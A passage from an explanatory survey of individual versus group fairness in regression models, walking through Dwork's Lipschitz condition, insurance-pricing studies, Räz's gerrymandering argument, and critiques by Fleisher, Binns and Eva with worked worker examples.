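Dwork and colleagues use an example from advertising to show what can go wrong when groups are distant. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and the metric sorts people into two classes, roughly by credit score. The lower class contains 90% of the minority and an equal number of people from the majority, or 10% of the majority. A lender shows the upper class a good loan offer and the lower class an ordinary one. If the lender replaced the ordinary offer with a hostile message, it would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10%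 of the majority, and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

Imposing parity as well creates a problem when the entire minority is in the lower class. Minority members must then see the good offer as often as the majority does, and majority members of the lower class must get the same treatment because they are similar to the minority members. As a result, almost everyone gets the same mix of offers, much like the solution with one prediction for all.

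Dwork and colleagues' proposal for "fair affirmative action" keeps statistical parity, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, and relaxes it only between groups. It has two steps:

1. Match minority members with majority members so that the total distance is as small as possible and similar minority members get similar matches.
2. Choose treatments for the majority under the Lipschitz condition, and give each minority member the treatment of their match. The lender's losses on the minority count in this choice.

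A person can also be matched at random to one of several people. If we apply the idea to the six workers and leave group 2 unchanged, group 1 gets 2, 3 and 4. The two workers who had 2 now have 3 and 2, so they are one unit apart, as they were after rank averaging, but this time nobody in group 2 loses anything. The proposal limits the conflict without removing it. On average, a minority member's largest excess over the permitted difference from any majority member is at most the average distance between matches.

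Dwork and colleagues give two reasons for relaxing the condition only between members of different groups. Distances between groups may be less reliable than distances within a group, and the metric may not capture potential that people couldn't develop because they lacked resources. The second reason could also justify changing the metric so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other. Some colleges do something similar by adding points to disadvantaged applicants' test scores. Under a metric based on rank within each group, rank averaging would treat people with the same rank equally.

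### Single predictions before and after

The theorems don't show how much individual predictions change in practice. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), who work for the insurer AXA, worried that customers would leave if a fairer model suddenly raised their premiums. In *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World*, they compared ordinary models with models trained for statistical parity using Agarwal and colleagues' method. For each data set, they gave the same 1,000 records to both models and subtracted one prediction from the other.

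The table shows the results for Communities and Crime with ordinary linear regression as the starting model. The outcome is a crime rate on a scale from 0 to 1. The slack sets how far the fair model may depart from parity. The group gap is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the groups' shares of predictions below the cut-off.

| Slack | Group gap | Average change | Largest decrease | Largest increase |
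|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.485 | | | |
| 0.23 | 0.480 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.125 |
| 0.10 | 0.288 | −0.035 | 0.423 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 0.063 | −0.063 | 0.722 | 0.125 |

At the strictest setting, the average prediction fell by 0.063, but one community's prediction fell by 0.722, almost three-quarters of the scale. The large decreases appear only as the slack shrinks, so parity is probably the cause. But the increase of 0.125 is just as large at the loosest setting, where the constraint barely binds, so it must come from something else in the fair algorithm, perhaps the way it rounds predictions to a grid.

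The choice of starting model also inflates some of the differences. When the starting model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, even the loosest setting gives an increase of 0.42 and a decrease of 0.28. Most of this change must come from replacing one kind of model with another.

The changes were smaller for law students' grades, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The strictest setting cut linear regression's group gap from 0.39 to 0.13 and moved no grade by more than 0.13.

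The results for the Adult income data are too odd to rely on. In 12 of 18 comparisons, the "fair" model had a larger group gap than the ordinary one, and some predicted probabilities apparently rose by more than 1, which is impossible for true probabilities.

A large change doesn't in itself violate individual fairness, which Ruf and Detyniecki state they did not set out to measure. If all similar communities moved down together, they would still be treated alike. Finding out whether similar communities had moved apart would require comparing them in pairs.

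Ruf and Detyniecki suggest simple repairs for the unwelcome changes. If the six workers' numbers are insurance premiums, rank averaging raises group 1's premiums by 0.5 and lowers group 2's by 0.5. One repair cancels every increase, so group 1 still pays 1, 2 and 3 and group 2 pays 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, but half the gap in averages remains. Another repair subtracts the largest increase from everyone's premium, so both groups pay 1, 2 and 3. This preserves parity, but the insurer loses a fifth of its revenue, and the two customers who both paid 2 now pay 2 and 1. A third repair fits all the changes into a chosen range, which protects individuals from extreme changes but may give up some parity.

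### An index with a group part and an individual part

Penalties such as f₁ and f₂ measure the two kinds of fairness separately. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* instead uses one index that splits into parts. It starts by giving each person a benefit,

bᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1,

which is 1 for someone whose prediction matches the record and higher for someone with a more favourable one. The index then measures how unequal the benefits are:

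I = (1 / 2n) · Σ [(bᵢ / b̄)² − 1],

where b̄ is the average benefit. Economists use the same formula, a *generalized entropy index*, for incomes. To get the part between groups, we replace each person's benefit with their group's average and recalculate. The remainder is inequality within groups.

The original experiments have only yes/no outcomes, but the formula also works for the four workers.

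| Model | Benefits of Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Q | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| R | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q are equally unfair overall. All of P's inequality is between the groups, and all of Q's is within them.

The total measures individual fairness only in a special sense, because it doesn't take into account who is similar to whom. It is zero whenever every prediction is wrong by the same amount in the same direction. With these benefits, the part between groups doesn't measure statistical parity. If the six workers' original predictions equal their wages, the index starts at zero. Rank averaging makes the predictions satisfy statistical parity, but it gives everyone in group 1 a benefit of 1.5 and everyone in group 2 a benefit of 0.5. The index therefore rises to 0.125,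 all of it between groups.

The paper proves a result about models that meet a given accuracy requirement. It compares the model with the lowest total inequality to the model with the lowest inequality between groups. If the second model has less inequality between groups than the first, it must have more inequality within groups and a higher total. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't show that a group constraint raises total inequality above that of an ordinary model.

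An experiment on COMPAS limited the difference in error rates between white and non-white defendants. As the limit tightened, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. At some intermediate settings, total inequality was higher than with no limit.

The between-group part can also be a very small share of the total index. When the researchers divided the COMPAS defendants by race and gender and varied the decision threshold of a logistic regression, the total index reached about 0.6, while the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. Dividing people into finer groups raises that share, and if each person were a separate group, the between-group part would equal the total index.

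### Pairs that measure groups

Comparing people in pairs doesn't make a measure individual. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, look at pairs in which one person has a higher outcome than the other, and ask how often the model puts them in the right order:

A(1 > 2) = Pr(ŷᵢ > ŷⱼ | yᵢ > yⱼ, i in group 1, j in group 2).

A(2 > 1) is the corresponding probability for pairs in which the member of group 2 has the higher outcome. This version of equality of opportunity requires the two probabilities to be equal. It is a group measure because each probability is an average over many pairs, and a mistake in one pair can offset a mistake in another.

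Among the four workers, two cross pairs have different outcomes. Ben earned more than Cal, and Dee earned more than Ana. Models P and Q both order these pairs correctly, so both numbers are 1 and both models pass. The measure excludes the other two cross pairs, Ana and Cal, and Ben and Dee, because their outcomes are tied, but these are the people whom individual fairness is meant to protect.

Narasimhan and colleagues also define a version of statistical parity that ignores outcomes. It requires that, when one person is drawn at random from each group, the two are equally likely to have the higher prediction. P fails because the member of group 1 has the higher prediction in three of the four cross-group pairs. Q passes, since each group has the higher prediction in two pairs, although it fails full statistical parity.

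In an experiment that predicted the grades of 27,234 law students, a fairness constraint reduced the gap between women and men in the share of pairs ordered correctly from 0.30 to 0.02, while the mean squared error rose only from 0.142 to 0.143. But the constrained model still gave the higher prediction to the student with the better record in only about 65% of pairs, and the constraint only made mistakes about equally common for women and men. On the Communities and Crime dataset, where the sensitive attribute was the percentage of black residents, the corresponding gap fell from 0.33 to 0.03, and the error rose by a third, from 0.021 to 0.028.

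### Insurance premiums

Insurers face the choice between the two kinds of fairness when they set premiums. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) contrasts two kinds of premium. An *actuarially fair* premium reflects all expected differences in claims, including those associated with a sensitive attribute. A *solidarity-fair* premium is the same for everyone who shares the same non-sensitive attributes. Under a solidarity-fair premium, a woman and a man with the same car and mileage pay the same, but men's average premium can still be higher if they drive more on average. The paper defines individual fairness using the same two thresholds, ε and δ, as Xu and Strohmer.

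The European Union's Gender Directive bans the use of gender in insurance pricing. Insurers must therefore charge otherwise identical men and women the same, but average premiums for men and women can differ. Ireland's private health insurance goes further and charges everyone on a plan the same premium, whatever their health, so low-risk customers subsidize high-risk ones. Within a plan, this satisfies both statistical parity and the Lipschitz condition, as any constant prediction does.

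*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2025) measures group and individual fairness on the same pricing models. Its group measure is the average premium for women divided by the average premium for men. For individual fairness, it finds each customer's nearest neighbour in the non-sensitive features, divides the difference in their premiums by the distance between them, and reports the 95th percentile of these ratios. This is close to the worst ratio under the Lipschitz condition, but it discards the highest 5% of ratios.

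No model did best on both measures. The Orthogonal model did well on group fairness, while Synthetic Control led on individual fairness. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, predicted claims more accurately than the generalized linear models insurers traditionally use, but it widened the disparities. Boonen and colleagues then searched for combinations of models that balance accuracy with several kinds of fairness, and found that these gave a better compromise than any single model.

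However, both measures can miss the conflict between the six workers. The group measure compares only averages, and the individual measure divides by a distance that is zero for a man and a woman who differ only in gender.

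## Whether similar treatment is enough for fairness

The conflict with statistical parity is more serious if similar treatment defines fairness than if it is only one sign of fairness. Dwork and colleagues wrote that their condition captures fairness, and many later researchers adopted it as a definition. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, raises four objections to defining fairness this way. The simplest is that a model can treat everyone equally badly. A better similarity metric would not fix this, though it would help with some of the other objections.

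### Treating everyone equally badly

Fleisher describes a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. Similar applicants get the same treatment because all applicants do, yet those who would have succeeded at college can rightly complain. Another system scores defendants on their risk of reoffending and gives similar defendants similar scores. Its creators then raise everyone's score by the same large amount, for no reason. The differences between scores stay the same, so similar defendants still get similar scores, but every defendant now looks more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

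The same thing happens in regression if we add 1 to each of model R's predictions. Neither the Lipschitz condition nor the pair penalty can detect this shift, and the local residuals stay at zero. The model also satisfies statistical parity and equality of opportunity, because both groups' predictions rose by the same amount. The objection therefore applies to any measure that only compares people, or groups, with one another. An auditor has to compare the average prediction, 3, with the average recorded wage, 2, to find the error.

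One reply is that these systems are unjust or inaccurate but not unfair. Fleisher answers that on John Rawls's influential theory, justice is fairness, and that nobody would correct a rejected applicant who called the blanket rejection unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* relates this kind of dispute to the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between cases where what a person is due depends on how others fare and cases where it doesn't. Some scholars use "fairness" only for the comparative kind. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, also argue that fairness measures should be based on comparisons. On that view, the defendants need some other standard to support their complaint. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "fairness", but an audit that reports only comparisons will miss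 the problem either way.

### Manipulating a model that still passes

A model can also satisfy the condition while harming one group more than another. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2023) defines gerrymandering a fairness measure as changing a model's predictions so that this measure stays intact while another measure changes more for one group than for the other. The change can be deliberate or accidental.

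Räz starts with a model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition and applies a function g to its predictions. If g never increases the difference between two numbers, the new model must satisfy the condition too:

|g(ŷᵢ) − g(ŷⱼ)| ≤ |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| ≤ L · d(i, j).

One such function is a *local contraction*, which gives everyone in a chosen interval the same prediction and shifts the other predictions to close the gap. Another is a *folding map*, which reverses the order of people within the interval and lowers every prediction above it by twice the interval's width. The table shows both functions applied to eight workers, using the interval from 2 to 3, which the local contraction reduces to 2.

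| Original prediction | People in group 1 | People in group 2 | After contraction | After folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Both groups start with an average prediction of 3. The contraction lowers the average to 2.25 in group 1 and 2.5 in group 2. Folding lowers it to 1.5 in group 1 and 2 in group 2, which doubles the gap to 0.5. Folding also puts the workers who had 3 below those who had 2.

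Räz proves that this happens whenever group 1 is at least as concentrated as group 2 at every point in the interval and equal shares of the two groups lie above it. Contracting the interval to its lower end then reduces group 1's average by at least as much as group 2's. Everyone above the interval moves down by its width, which lowers both averages equally because the shares are equal. Each person inside the interval moves down by their distance from its lower end, and at least as large a share of group 1 as of group 2 is at each point there.

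Pairwise scores can even improve as a result. No difference between two predictions grows, so the share of violating pairs, the average excess, the worst ratio and the pair penalty f₁ can only fall or stay the same. This is true under any metric, so choosing a better one wouldn't prevent it.

The manipulation works only when the groups' predictions have different distributions, usually makes the model less accurate, and also hurts members of the other group who are in the interval. A contraction can also arise innocently, for instance when an agency sorts scores into risk bands. Räz considers order-preserving contractions the harder problem, because checking who ranks above whom won't reveal them.

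Even the uniform shift in Fleisher's example can hurt one group more if a cut-off stays fixed. Suppose an employer interviews everyone in the table with an original prediction of at least 3. If all predictions are lowered by 1 and the cut-off stays at 3, group 1 goes from three interviews to one, and group 2 from two to one. Räz notes that people who shift the predictions would normally shift the cut-off as well.

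As a remedy, Räz recommends that a model preserve other relationships where they matter, such as the order of people, and that analysts combine individual fairness with group measures. Requiring the model to preserve order would rule out the folding, and comparing group averages would reveal both changes in the table. But an order requirement needs more information than the Lipschitz condition does, because the distance between two people doesn't show which of them is better qualified.

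Ben-David and colleagues also want individual fairness to have a direction, for example by ordering the possible decisions, and want any violation to be provable with finite evidence. The Lipschitz condition has no direction, because it limits only the size of the difference between predictions. It does meet the evidence requirement, since two people and their predictions are enough to prove a violation.

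### What the metric has to settle first

Fleisher's second objection is that the metric can contain prejudice. When people judge who is similar, collecting more judgements reduces random mistakes but leaves any bias that the judges share. For example, the method of Olson and colleagues allows for random errors in the answers, but if the whole panel undervalued the same kind of experience, the method would learn that prejudice as part of the metric. Fleisher recommends adding group measures, which can expose a bias that appears only in aggregate results.

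A metric can also be so permissive that it rules out nothing. Räz considers one that sets the distance between any two different people to 1. If predictions run from 0 to 1, no two can differ by more than 1, so every model satisfies the condition with L = 1. This metric requires only data detailed enough to tell everyone apart, such as fingerprints or photographs. A metric that gives a lot of weight to small personal details has the same fault to a lesser degree.

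A fairness rule that bases similarity on outcomes may still restrict the model very little. Räz examines a rule under which two people with exactly the same probabilities of each true outcome must get the same distribution of predictions. With detailed data, hardly any two people will have exactly the same probabilities, so the rule will rarely apply.

A better metric would solve both problems, but choosing one takes a prior judgement about what is fair. This is the circularity objection. Fleisher illustrates it with two universities that train models on their past admissions decisions:

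- At one, the model learns to prefer white applicants. It is good at predicting success, because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back.
- The other adds points to black applicants' test scores, to allow for possible bias in the test and less access to preparation. A suitable metric there would treat a white applicant with 1400 points as similar to a black applicant with 1250.

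For each university, one can construct a race-aware metric under which the model satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The idea of similarity doesn't explain why one metric is acceptable and the other isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about COMPAS. "Treat like cases alike" could mean that people equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, so both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to the principle.

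Defenders can reply that the condition is still useful because it combines many moral judgements and applies them consistently. Fleisher finds this promising, though it gives up the claim that the condition defines fairness. The reply is a good one for an auditor, because once a university has decided that 1400 and 1250 are equivalent, that decision affects thousands of pairs of applicants, and a model could violate it without anyone noticing. Other measures also need prior judgements, since the pair penalty assumes that recorded outcomes reflect merit, and group fairness requires a choice of groups. Circularity is therefore an objection to defining fairness by any of these measures, but not to using them to check a model.

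Fleisher's last objection is that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Bridget and Claire, two college applicants, have the same grades and the same test score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still can't decide.

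Fleisher adds an ideal applicant, Alice, and measures everyone's distance from her. If being undecided between two applicants means they are equally far from Alice, then Bridget must be as far from Alice as Claire was with a score of 1300, and also as far as Claire is with 1320. But the higher score brings Claire closer to Alice, so no set of distances can satisfy all three requirements.

The contradiction depends on treating indecision as exact equality. If the committee is undecided whenever two distances differ by less than 0.2, we could set Bridget's distance at 5 and let Claire's move from 5 to 4.9. Fleisher could answer that such numbers are arbitrary, because there is no exchange rate between charity work and science prizes. A partial ranking would need less precision, but it couldn't specify how far apart two predictions may be. The pair penalty avoids the problem by using a single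 recorded outcome, the wage, to determine how much charity work is worth. A regression model has to put Bridget and Claire on one numerical scale, with or without a metric.

Fleisher still sees a role for the condition. A clear violation is evidence of unfairness. Meeting the condition is evidence of fairness, but other findings, such as an unexpected gap between groups, can outweigh it. Analysts should therefore routinely use individual and group measures together, and choose carefully which tasks to apply the condition to.

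Violating the condition doesn't prove that a model is unfair. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan, who note that strictly treating like cases alike would forbid sharp age limits, such as a minimum driving age. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) show in *Preference-Informed Fairness* that the condition can also give people outcomes they like less when their preferences differ. If a model assigned working hours, for example, two equally qualified people might want very different numbers of hours. This is less of a problem for wages, since nearly everyone prefers a higher wage.

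### One commitment or two

Reuben Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* uses the need for prior judgements to argue that the two kinds of fairness don't conflict in principle. Both can express the same commitments to consistency and equality. People disagree about which differences between individuals are legitimate.

Suppose applicants from group A have lower test scores than those from group B. If a college believes that adversity lowers group A's scores by an average of 100 points, it can use a metric that treats 1500 points in group A as similar to 1600 in group B. The same belief could justify statistical parity. If the college instead believes that the gap results from free choices, it can compare unadjusted scores. It could also use a group measure such as *equal calibration*, under which applicants with the same prediction do equally well on average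 in both groups.

| Belief about the gap between groups | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from personal choices | Unadjusted similarity metric | Equal calibration |
| It comes from unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Binns argues that the apparent conflict between individual and group fairness comes from different beliefs about why the groups' scores differ. In this view, an applicant from group B who loses a college place to someone from group A with a lower score is disputing the college's belief about the cause of the difference.

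This fits the six workers from the previous section, whose original predictions were 1, 2 and 3 in group 1 and 2, 3 and 4 in group 2. If discrimination lowered each prediction in group 1 by one unit, rank averaging gives equal workers the same prediction.

Binns describes the two beliefs as the ends of a spectrum, and the reconciliation works less well between them. Suppose discrimination lowered each group 1 member's prediction by only half a unit. Their corrected predictions would be 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. To achieve parity by rank averaging, the employer would give both groups 1.75, 2.75 and 3.75. The gap between a group 1 worker at 2.5 and a group 2 worker at 2 would then grow from half a unit to a full unit. The employer could instead allow a gap of 0.5 between the groups' averages, but would have to give up full parity and know how much of the original gap was unjust.

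Binns also argues that individual fairness does not provide *individual justice*, which requires decision-makers to assess each case on its own. A model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same data, so it still generalizes from other people. Räz replies that sufficiently detailed data distinguish everyone, so individual fairness can allow a separate decision for each person. But in Räz's example it allows any decision at all, so it offers little protection against arbitrary ones.

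Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, develop Binns's position with a causal model. They imagine a fair world in which sensitive attributes have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. People are equals if they would be equal in that world, and a model trained there satisfies statistical parity and equality of opportunity as well as individual fairness. Leininger and colleagues approximate this world by adjusting the data before training, and they report that in simulations and on American mortgage data, the adjusted data meet several fairness criteria without a loss of accuracy.

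The result depends on how accuracy and similarity are defined. The method measures accuracy against outcomes in the fair world, and its basic version treats every effect of the sensitive attribute as unjust. It also needs a correct causal model that includes all important common causes. A lender who doesn't know why repayment rates differ can't resolve the conflict this way.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that real trade-offs remain. They say the incompatibilities reflect "deeper normative tensions" and that neither kind of fairness is enough alone. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) takes a similar view. Binns's argument is strongest where people disagree about the causes of a gap. It helps less when they agree about the causes but have only one model and incomplete data to correct for them.

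### Comparing groups instead of people

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, would keep the principle of similar treatment but apply it to groups. Eva had proposed the measure, *base rate tracking*, in 2022. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the trait that a model predicts, such as defaulting on a loan. The difference between two groups' average risk scores must equal the difference between their base rates. For numerical outcomes, the natural counterpart is

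average ŷ in group 1 − average ŷ in group 2 = average y in group 1 − average y in group 2.

The gap in predictions must therefore equal the gap in outcomes. The rule against a larger gap is a Lipschitz condition for groups. The rule against a smaller gap has no counterpart in the original condition, which allows a model to treat very different people alike. Eva calls the individual version of this second rule the inverse Lipschitz condition.

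Base rate tracking compares group averages, so it needs no similarity metric. Eva thinks nobody has a sound general method for finding one. If an algorithm chooses the features that make people similar, it is also a predictive model whose fairness has to be checked. Checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and so on without end. Equally accurate algorithms can also select different features and so produce different metrics. This is a good argument against metrics that an algorithm derives from the outcomes, but it has less force against a metric that a regulator chooses openly and defends on moral grounds.

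Base rate tracking would detect both of Räz's manipulations in the table above if the workers' wages equalled their original predictions. Model P would also fail it. But it compares only averages, so model Q passes, as does the model that adds 1 to everyone's prediction. Because it relies on recorded outcomes, it would also require a model to reproduce a pay gap that resulted from discrimination. Eva separates the fairness of predictions from the fairness of the data and of any later decisions, so a decision-maker could still correct for the gap afterwards.

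Eva considers six abuses that Dwork and colleagues wanted their Lipschitz condition to prevent, and finds base rate tracking about as effective as that condition against four of them, including redlining. Base rate tracking can miss the other two, deliberately choosing unqualified minority applicants and reverse tokenism, because swapping the scores of a strong and a weak applicant in the same group leaves the group's average unchanged. Eva replies that other group measures, such as equal error rates, would detect many such swaps, and that the Lipschitz condition can't detect any without a similarity metric.

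That reply is weak for reverse tokenism, which may involve only one person. In a group of 1,000, one wrongful rejection changes the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance. People also don't need a complete metric to notice that a bank has rejected an outstanding applicant while accepting others just as good. Eva also notes that base rate tracking is incompatible with equal rates of both false positives and false negatives except in trivial cases, so an auditor can use these group measures together as warning signs but can't require all of them to hold at once.

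The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the lower limit. Eva considers it unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier, but airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people see this as the fair way to do it. Ireland's flat health insurance premiums are similar. The ordinary Lipschitz condition allows such equal treatment, but it also allows the college to reject everyone.
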